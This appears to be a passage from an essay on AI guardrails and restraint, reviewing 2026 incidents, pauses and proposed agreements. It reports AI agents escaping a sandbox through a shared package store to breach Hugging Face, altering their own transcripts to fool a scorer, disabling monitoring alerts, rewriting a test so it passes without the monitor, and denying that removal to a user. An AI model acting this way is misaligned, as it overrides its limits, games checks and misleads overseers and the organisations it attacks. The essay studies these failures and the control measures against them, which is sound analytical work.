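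A customer who doesn't repeat the safety tests after training may never learn that anything has changed. The developer's published results will still be accurate, but only for the original model. This kind of accident affects intrinsic controls but leaves a separate filter on the company's servers unchanged, which is a good reason to have one.

Wrong settings can also remove a barrier. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. It also reported that a malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. The models were supposed to attack only test targets, but nothing in the setup reliably confined them to those targets.

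Some of the guardrails were removed deliberately. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the models were running without the monitoring and filters that Anthropic uses on its public versions. The configuration mistake removed one protection when others were already missing.

### Switched off for a test

Developers have a good reason to test models without some of their safeguards. Suppose a model can solve 80 out of 100 hacking problems, but its filters block 70 of those solutions. A test with the filters on would give a score of 10. That score would reflect what an ordinary customer could do, but it would badly understate what someone could do with a stolen copy or a jailbreak. The developer needs the score of 80 to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

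Such a test is most dangerous when the model is most capable, and the developer doesn't know how capable it is until the test is over. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test called ExploitGym, in which agents must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

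The agents worked in sandboxes, with no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another. But they could fetch software packages from a shared store inside OpenAI, and they used it as a message board. The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file | No response |
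| Late May | Some used the store to reach the internet | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| June 26–27 | Some gained administrator access to the store | After an alert about related activity, on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 4–7 | Their heavy use made the store crash | Engineers took it offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| July 8–10 | They built a new message board, reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face passwords | No response |
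| July 11–13 | They broke into Hugging Face | No response |
| July 19–20 | They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | After another alert, OpenAI began stopping the tests and traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents |

OpenAI's technical report adds that the staff who investigated the June alert had already connected it to ExploitGym and the improvised message board. But the leaders who handled the crash in July didn't understand that agents were communicating through the store, or why it mattered. The technical report concludes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while a shorter account OpenAI published the same day concludes that they "should have".

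OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its public models from attacking computers, because they would have spoiled the measurement. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that the company uses with customers. In a later OpenAI test, a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym less than a hundredth as often when it had ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

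OpenAI was also not running the monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and the need to measure the model's full ability is a much weaker excuse for this. Unlike a filter that blocks attacks, a monitor that only alerts a person doesn't change the score unless someone acts on the alert, so OpenAI could have taken the same measurement while watching what the model was doing. It had used these monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but had not extended them to these tests.

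With the other layers missing, a lot depended on the sandbox, which failed. The agents escaped by combining previously unknown weaknesses in the software store. The incident involved both removed safeguards and a failed one, and neither problem alone would probably have led to the same result. An agent in a perfect sandbox could not have reached Hugging Face even with every filter off. If the monitors had been on, people would have had a chance to stop the agents after they escaped.

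As a test, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

This is encouraging, but the replay probably makes monitoring look better than it would have been, because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this sort of behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. In June, an alert went off and staff found the cause, but the test continued. The early warning might have had the same result under the old rules for responding.

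A later incident is better evidence because it wasn't a replay. In September, another model used a configuration mistake to reach the internet during training. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. The monitoring didn't prevent the breach, but it gave people a chance to limit the consequences.

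### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack.

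Wijk and colleagues think that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scoring program would also check whether they had found the codes as intended, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

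Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to join, and some objected to particular tactics. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly took part. Training had evidently given them some sense of the limits, but for most, that sense was too weak to outweigh the influence of other agents and the pull of an unfinished task.

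The investigators also found that some agents tried to undermine another kind of safeguard, the record of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents in the data showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, agents had succeeded in places, so the record showed a different command from the one that had run. The alterations the investigators saw were all small, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scoring program rather than people, but such changes could also mislead a monitor that relies on the same record.

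The agents made no comparable effort to disguise their written reasoning, so investigators could learn a lot about their motives from it. They might have learned less from Astra's reasoning, which is sparser.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days in total on OpenAI's premises, and concentrated on July 7 to 13. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their account, but they say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI had responded to the warnings, so the account of who missed which signal comes from OpenAI alone.

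### Safeguards that never reach internal models

Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies run models without their usual protections. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside AI companies haven't necessarily had much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought running models with their cyber safeguards off might have contributed to some recent incidents. Chan gave no figure for how common the practice is, and Gioino notes that he didn't point to a specific case.

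The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both fit his description, but two companies' worst incidents can't show what happens in ordinary use. OpenAI has also changed its practice since July. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning for every training run or test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For models of Astra's class, the requirement also covers all other internal tool use.

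Chan's more lasting point is that the tests a company publishes may not cover the riskiest use of its model. A company might test the public version, with its filters and standing instructions, and correctly report that it rarely misbehaves. Its staff may already have been using an earlier version without those protections for months.

### Stripped by users

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it, and its developer cannot undo the change. In May 2026, the Financial Times used a free program to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than 10 minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the story. Altered models then responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation that the original versions were supposed to refuse.

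The program's creator told the newspaper that, by his own count, people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, or about 3,700 times each. One person may download several models, or the same model several times, and the counts don't show what anyone did with them. The tests show that removing refusals no longer takes much skill, but they don't establish that the answers were accurate or would have helped a criminal.

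People can have legitimate reasons for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-source model to defend itself against the attack by OpenAI's agents, because the guardrails on American models had hindered its defence. Even careful people may choose a model without guardrails if their only other choice is one whose guardrails block their work.

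Companies that keep a model on their own servers can reduce refusals for selected users, such as verified security teams. Meta and Google can't do this for a model that anybody can download. Google calls the removal of refusals a known challenge for all open models, and points to its pre-release safety tests. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company doesn't release versions it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. For an open-weight model, that decision has to be based on what the model can do after somebody has removed its refusals.

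The most promising technical reply is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to reveal if its refusals are removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained fairly small models (6.9 billion parameters) from scratch on data filtered to remove material useful for biological weapons. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million word fragments of such material. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by existing methods applied after training, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities.

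However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering therefore hinders an attacker who already has the right documents less than a novice who doesn't know what to look for. It is also much harder to apply to hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that a model trained without harmful material might be "naive" and fail to detect that somebody was using it for a malicious purpose. A company might therefore want to keep enough of this material in its hosted model's training data for the model to recognise danger, and filter out more of it for its open-weight model. Filtering training data is a form of restraint, and it survives tampering better than a refusal because there is no safeguard for the user to remove.

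### Overruled by a customer

A government can demand the removal of a limit that a developer wants to keep. In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. This argument is close to the Red Cross's objection to weapons whose effects nobody can predict. On surveillance, the company was concerned that the law had not kept up with AI. A government can lawfully buy a lot of data about people's movements and contacts, and AI could combine scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anybody's life. A legal use of AI might therefore still do the harm that the legal protections were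 meant to prevent.

The department replied that it did not want to conduct illegal surveillance or use weapons without human involvement, and that the law and its own policies already governed both. It objected to a private supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Unlike a company's managers, elected governments answer to voters and courts, and a commander can't wait during an operation for a supplier's approval. This is a strong argument about who should have authority, but it doesn't show that the technology is reliable enough for the uses in question.

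Neither side gave way, and in late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order and said it would keep control of its safeguards. Later in the year, a Business Today headline about Anthropic expanding another government deal still referred to a Pentagon blacklist of the company.

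The dispute was over limits in the terms of use rather than guardrails, but those terms determine which guardrails a supplier may keep. If a contract allows every lawful use, a filter that blocks a lawful military request is a defect, and the customer can insist that the supplier remove it. A developer that refuses may keep its guardrails but lose the customer to a competitor with looser ones.

### Turned off by the system itself

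Unlike in the Hugging Face incident, the agents in the two cases that OpenAI reported in October 2026 weren't trying to break into anything. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes both cases in some detail.

In the first case, on October 3, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' feedback from the messaging program Slack into test tasks, and told it not to post in Slack while it searched. The work stalled at a monitor that looks for signs of misbehaviour, and the agent began repairing the process with help from a second agent.

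At first, the agent decided that the instruction about messages didn't apply to automatic safety alerts. The second agent agreed and warned against silencing them. Then the first agent changed its mind and ordered the alerts turned off. The monitor kept recording its findings but no longer alerted anyone. The first agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true but left out the important fact that the alerts were off.

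Three days later, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of one program into another, using existing code as a model. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When Astra passed the job to a helper, it weakened this instruction to require monitoring only "as appropriate" to the code they were copying. Astra and the helper both treated that as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that passed only if the monitor was missing.

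Astra reported that the work was finished and did not mention the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, Astra denied doing so. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), Astra said it had not deleted the monitoring that was in operation, a claim OpenAI treats as false. The article also reports that OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened. Neither received the highest severity rating, so nothing stopped the agents automatically.

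Monitoring thus worked on the agents but not on what they built. OpenAI has also seen an agent launch a new program with monitoring turned off in several cases. The company could still watch the agent, but not the new program. An agent that can start other agents needs a rule that each of them inherits the same protections. Otherwise, the unmonitored part of the system will grow with every task the agent delegates.

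OpenAI offers two possible explanations, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*. The first is "benign overpersistence", in which the agents were too eager to finish the job and follow their instructions, and treated the monitor like any other obstacle. The second is "a propensity to evade misalignment monitoring in particular", in which something in their training has made them inclined to avoid being watched. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation" for the behaviour.

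The company plans to compare agents' behavior in matched pairs of situations, rerun the agents from the point where they made their decisions, and examine the models' internal activity. A matched pair might give agents the same ambiguous instruction about two parts of a program, a monitor and an equally inconvenient but unimportant tool. If the agents removed each in 10% of runs, overeagerness would be the more likely explanation. If they removed the tool in 10% and the monitor in 30%, the company would have reason to suspect that they were avoiding monitoring.

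The evidence so far fits either explanation. Human programmers also misread instructions and delete things they should have kept, and the agents didn't mention a wish to escape control in their discussions, as far as the published accounts show. But Astra's denial is hard to explain only as eagerness to finish, because the work was already done. Astra may have been mistaken about what it had changed, or may have been trying to give the user a welcome answer. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. The incidents show that such behaviour recurs, but they are too varied to explain these two cases.

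An agent that removes a safeguard through overeagerness leaves people just as unprotected as one that removes it to evade monitoring. The reason still matters when choosing a remedy. Clearer instructions and better training might correct a misunderstanding, but an agent inclined to evade monitoring might look for another way to do so.

In response, OpenAI has specifically instructed its automatic reviewer, an AI system that checks what its internal coding agents propose to do, to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of work that agents run, and to automatically end any work that doesn't meet the requirements.

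The second change looks stronger. An AI reviewer may make the same mistake as the agent it reviews, such as accepting that an instruction not to send messages covers safety alerts. A program that stops all work unless it receives a regular signal from the monitor doesn't have to interpret instructions. It would still need protection from the agents, which rewrote a test in the Astra case. The safest arrangement would keep the program and its settings where the agents don't have permission to change them, in line with NIOSH's advice on machine guards. The off-switch game gives a reason to want a system that chooses to leave its safeguards alone, but these cases show why engineers shouldn't depend on that choice.

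### What engineering can prevent

Better engineering could prevent many of these removals. Developers could program a test to start only after it has confirmed that its monitor is running and that it can't reach the internet. A company that offers further training could automatically repeat the safety tests on the new model before anyone uses it. Developers could also remove agents' permission to edit their own monitoring. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, and most of it resembles precautions that factories and software companies already take.

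According to the German surveys, engineers should also ask why somebody would want the guardrail off. If a machine has no safe way to clear a jam, the operator has a reason to disable its guard. A setting that runs the machine slowly while the guard is open lets the operator do the job with some protection. For AI capability tests, the equivalent would be a setting that turns off the filters but keeps the monitor on and physically disconnects the network. The tester would still get an accurate score and would have no reason to improvise a way around the guardrails.

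People with rights over a system can also remove its guardrails. Someone who owns a copy of an open-weight model can change it, and no safeguard built into the model can reliably prevent this, because the owner can change the safeguard too. The developer has to act before release, either by filtering the training data to make tampering less useful or by keeping the weights private to avoid it.

The developer's managers have similar power. Engineers can require two people to approve the removal of a monitor and keep a record that neither can erase. This protects against a careless employee or an overeager agent, but managers can change the rule, perhaps because a competitor is about to release a better model. A government may be able to order the change or buy from another developer. Even a technically perfect guardrail would not settle whether managers or governments should use that power,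 which is a question for laws, contracts and outside inspection.

Reliability claims should account for the possibility that guardrails will be removed. If a developer estimates a 0.05% chance that an agent will get past its monitor, a regulator should also ask who can turn the monitor off, how often they have done so, and whether anyone outside the company would find out.

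## Whether restraint is more reliable

Restraint, like guardrails, can fail, be too lax or disappear. A chemical plant can't leak a poison it doesn't hold, but if one company declines to build an AI system, another may build it, and the people who chose restraint can change their minds.

### When others build it anyway

A developer that declines to build a dangerous system removes its own share of the risk but may do little about everyone else's. Suppose five companies are building such systems. Four each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster this year, and the fifth, which is more careful, has a 0.5% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.995, or about 8.2%. If the careful company stops, the chance falls only to 7.8%. If its customers and staff move to the other four, and the extra work raises each one's risk to 2.2%, the chance rises to 8.5%.

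The objection applies most to careful companies, which are probably the most likely to stop. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have similar abilities. OpenAI has an interest in believing this, but the prediction fits the UK AI Security Institute's view that a given ability gets cheaper to develop every year.

Each company could promise to stop as long as the others do. But such promises can all fail together, because one company that breaks its promise releases all the others from theirs.

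### What inspectors could check

An agreement to stop together needs some way to detect cheating, since each party might gain by continuing in secret. Detection can deter cheating without being perfect. Suppose a company gains 10 from a secret training run if it goes undetected and loses 30 if inspectors find it. If they find it with probability d, the expected gain from cheating is 10(1 − d) − 30d, or 10 − 40d, which is negative once d is above 25%. This works only if somebody can impose the penalty, which is difficult when the cheater is a country with nuclear weapons.

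Hardware is the easiest thing to check. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them, so governments could keep a register of who buys them and where they go. If a training run needs 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, the developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Inspectors could look for such a site by checking power connections or satellite pictures.

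Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors could repeat parts of it to see whether the fingerprints match. If 1% of registered chips had taken part in a forbidden run, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one of them. However, the rounding that makes chatbots' answers vary can also affect a repeated training run, so inspectors would have to allow small differences without leaving room for fraud. They would also miss any unregistered chips.

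Other activity would be much harder to detect. A developer could split the run among ten 4-megawatt sites, which would look like ordinary data centres, though training would probably be slower. Further training of an existing model can take far less computing than building one from scratch. A stolen model fits on a few disks, and a better training method may exist only in researchers' heads.

Outsiders would have trouble confirming even a pause that a company had announced. When OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, its other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so its electricity use might not have fallen noticeably. Reviewers with access to a company's systems can see more. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from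 monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Limits that miss the danger

A limit can hold perfectly and still permit the systems that its authors wanted to prevent. Many proposals limit the computing used in training, because developers can calculate it beforehand and inspectors have some hope of checking it. A common estimate is

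operations ≈ 6 × parameters × word fragments in the training data

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is just below 10²⁵, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties on its developer.

A ban with a limit of 10²⁵ would permit this model, however dangerous it turned out to be. The limit would also become laxer as methods improved. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a developer could reach the same ability with an eighth of the computing. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but it would then cover more harmless models, and inspectors would have to look for smaller training runs.

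OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells, so a size limit that allowed Sol would probably have allowed this model too. Much of the danger came from the agents using very large amounts of reasoning and pooling the computing power of runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. A ban on releasing the model would not have prevented the attack, because it happened during internal testing.

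Restraint that depends on test results has a similar weakness, since a developer may not know it has a reason to stop. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that seen in its 2026 incidents.

### A pledge that lapsed

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for its models' abilities. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on plans for improving safety, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on reports about the models' risks.

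The company argues that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The example of the five companies shows how this could be true.

Transformer, an AI policy publication, headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The case against the new policy is that its pledge binds only a company with a clear lead, and since the leading AI companies are often nearly level, it will seldom apply. The pledge also lapses when the company is under most pressure to cut corners. If two companies with this policy were level, neither would have to pause, even if both thought their systems unsafe.

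*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses promises between countries, but two of the problems it describes also apply to companies. First, a promise holds only while the promisor would lose more than it would gain by breaking it, and more powerful AI increases the gain. A company that would lose $5 billion through lost trust if it broke its word will turn down $1 billion to keep it, but perhaps not $20 billion. Second, the people in charge may leave or change their minds. A pledge made when AI was weaker is therefore poor evidence of what the company will do when AI is stronger.

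A company can abandon restraint fastest when it has already built the system. It can release a withheld model in a day, or lose it to a thief, whereas training a model first may take months, which gives everyone else some warning. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of a new model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for more than a month*. The delay applied Kletz's principle almost literally, since nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist.

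### The pauses of 2026

Voluntary pauses continued after February, and both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work later in the year. Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for the attempts that score well.

| What stopped | Why | How long | Position by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might be a very capable hacker | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until August 28 | Restarted |
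| Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent reached the internet on September 20 | Until October 1 | Restarted without internet access |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | It exceeded its authority in tests | Cancelled | OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic's hacking tests of unreleased models | Its models had broken into real systems | Over by August 31; the in-house halt was brief | Restarted, but all in-house tests lost live internet access in October |
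| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning tasks | The same incidents | Several weeks | Most had restarted by August 31, while some still awaited review or a better monitor |

One of OpenAI's earlier promises seems to have worked in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs after the largest run restarted.

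The September pause covered more work. In its safety case, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. When an agent did so, OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused the rest until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system against further attacks. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI also gave up training the model involved. The wider pause lasted at most 11 days, because it began after September 20 and training restarted on October 1.

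The same incident showed that an order to stop can fail like any other safeguard. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In testing, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released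 GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for an upgrade. If the new version corrected the faults, restraint worked as it should, but the release alone doesn't establish that they were corrected.

Anthropic's pauses are harder to measure because it gave fewer dates. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an outside commentary, judges Anthropic's reinforcement learning pause smaller than OpenAI's. The company went further in October, cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control and track its agents, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

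Anthropic had also slowed down in the spring, before it disclosed any of these incidents. It was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month while it rebuilt its checks, and it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

To test the effect of such tasks, Anthropic later trained a model on 80 that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Ordinary training mixes faulty tasks with many sound ones, so the experiment probably exaggerates their effect. It still suggests that a pause can remove some causes of misbehaviour, as well as give engineers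 time to build better safeguards. But the freeze left some faults in place because reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic thinks these faults may have contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July.

These pauses are good evidence that companies will give up some speed for safety. They also cost money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it watches, and experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. These are small costs for a company that by November was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The pauses were also short, most came after a guardrail had failed, and each company decided when to end its own. They don't show whether a company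 would stop for a year while a competitor overtook it.

### Proposals to slow down together

Anthropic distinguishes between one company slowing down alone and the whole industry slowing down together. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which calls for more coordination. The company wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for such coordination as soon as possible. An agreement to slow down may not be lawful, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. A government would probably have to approve or impose one.

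Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators inside a company could confirm that a pause was happening, which outsiders can hardly do now. But their presence alone would not slow development, and the steps that would slow it need competitors and governments to agree.

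On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes report that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The reported terms concern guardrails and their supervision, and do not limit what the companies may build. The auditors might still be useful if a later agreement set such limits.

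The United States and China have also started to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it does not commit either country to slow down.

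*Demonstrating Restraint* deals with a danger that would remain if the United States went ahead with very powerful AI. Patell and Guest use "restraint" differently, to mean that the United States might acquire such AI but would convince its rivals that it won't use it to threaten their survival. Without that assurance, a frightened rival might attack before the AI was ready. A public promise would probably not be enough, because an aggressive government could make the same promise and wait. Patell and Guest therefore also consider measures that would make the threat difficult or impossible to carry out. They think persuasion would be hard if everybody were certain that the United States would gain this power alone, and easier if rivals were unsure. Their plan wouldn't prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, but a treaty to slow down would also be hard to agree on unless each side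 could make its promises believable.

### The case against slowing down

Trump has refused to slow AI development. On the day he signed the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and a few days earlier he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". The national security argument is that an American pause would let China catch up or move ahead, with consequences for trade and war. The weaknesses in verification strengthen this argument if China might continue in secret.

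ETV Bharat reports a different objection from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If companies already stop when they have good reason, a treaty might add little. But this relies on every leading company judging its own systems well, even when delays become expensive.

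Slowing down also means losing some benefits. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its sandboxes, and they found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. The Straits Times reports that they have now released one. If nobody had been allowed to run agents this capable, a criminal might have found the flaw first.

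Longer delays do more harm. If AI would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, delaying the treatment by two weeks would result in about 3,800 more deaths, and delaying it by ten years would result in a million. Supporters of restraint can answer that more specialised tools might find the treatment, and that a short pause does little harm compared with the disaster it might prevent. This answer supports a pause of weeks better than it supports a ban with no end date.

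Competition gives a country a reason not to stop alone, but not a reason to refuse an agreement under which everyone stops. Racing also carries military risks. Winning the race will not make a country safer if its rivals go to war to stop it. The researchers whom Patell and Guest cite disagree widely about how likely such a preventive attack would be.

### Asilomar and the test bans

People who think restraint can work often cite the early history of genetic engineering. In July 1974, scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. Scientists generally complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could continue with precautions that matched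 the risk.

After about seven months, guardrails replaced most of the moratorium. Some were physical barriers, and others were bacteria weakened so that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

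Nuclear testing is a harder case because the parties were enemies. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell a small test from an earthquake.

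The 1963 treaty worked well within its scope. The signatories moved their tests underground, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but they kept developing weapons. France and China did not sign and continued to test in the atmosphere for years. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never formally taken effect. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon from 1999 to 2025. By the late 1990s, the older nuclear powers had already conducted hundreds of tests and could learn much of what they still wanted to know from computer simulations.

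| Condition | Genetic engineering, 1974–76 | Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | A fairly small scientific field | Three governments | Several companies and at least two governments |
| What encouraged compliance | Professional reputation, then research grants | The threat that others would resume | Reputation, and the companies' own rules |
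| Whether outsiders could detect a breach | With difficulty | Yes, from fallout and other traces | Perhaps for very large training runs |
| What the parties gave up | Months of research | Little, since tests could move underground | Sales, and possibly a military advantage |

The pauses of 2026 resemble Asilomar because developers stopped briefly, improved their containment and resumed. But no funding body has the same power over AI companies, which raise money from customers and investors. In 1974 hardly anyone was making money from the new genetic methods, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut. AI developers also have no equivalent of the weakened bacteria, since an escaped model can run on any suitable computer.

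A limit on very large training runs would be the closest equivalent of the 1963 treaty, because only a few countries and companies could break it and the power supply would be hard to hide. Work on dangerous systems might then move to smaller runs, further training and internal use, as nuclear testing moved underground. Such a limit could still slow the most expensive projects, just as the treaty reduced fallout without ending the arms race.

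Also, the governments that signed in 1963 had been frightened by the Cuban missile crisis, which had brought them close to nuclear war less than a year before. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", but it led only to a two-week pause in one kind of training, and the largest run had resumed before the end of August.

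## When a fallible guardrail is good enough

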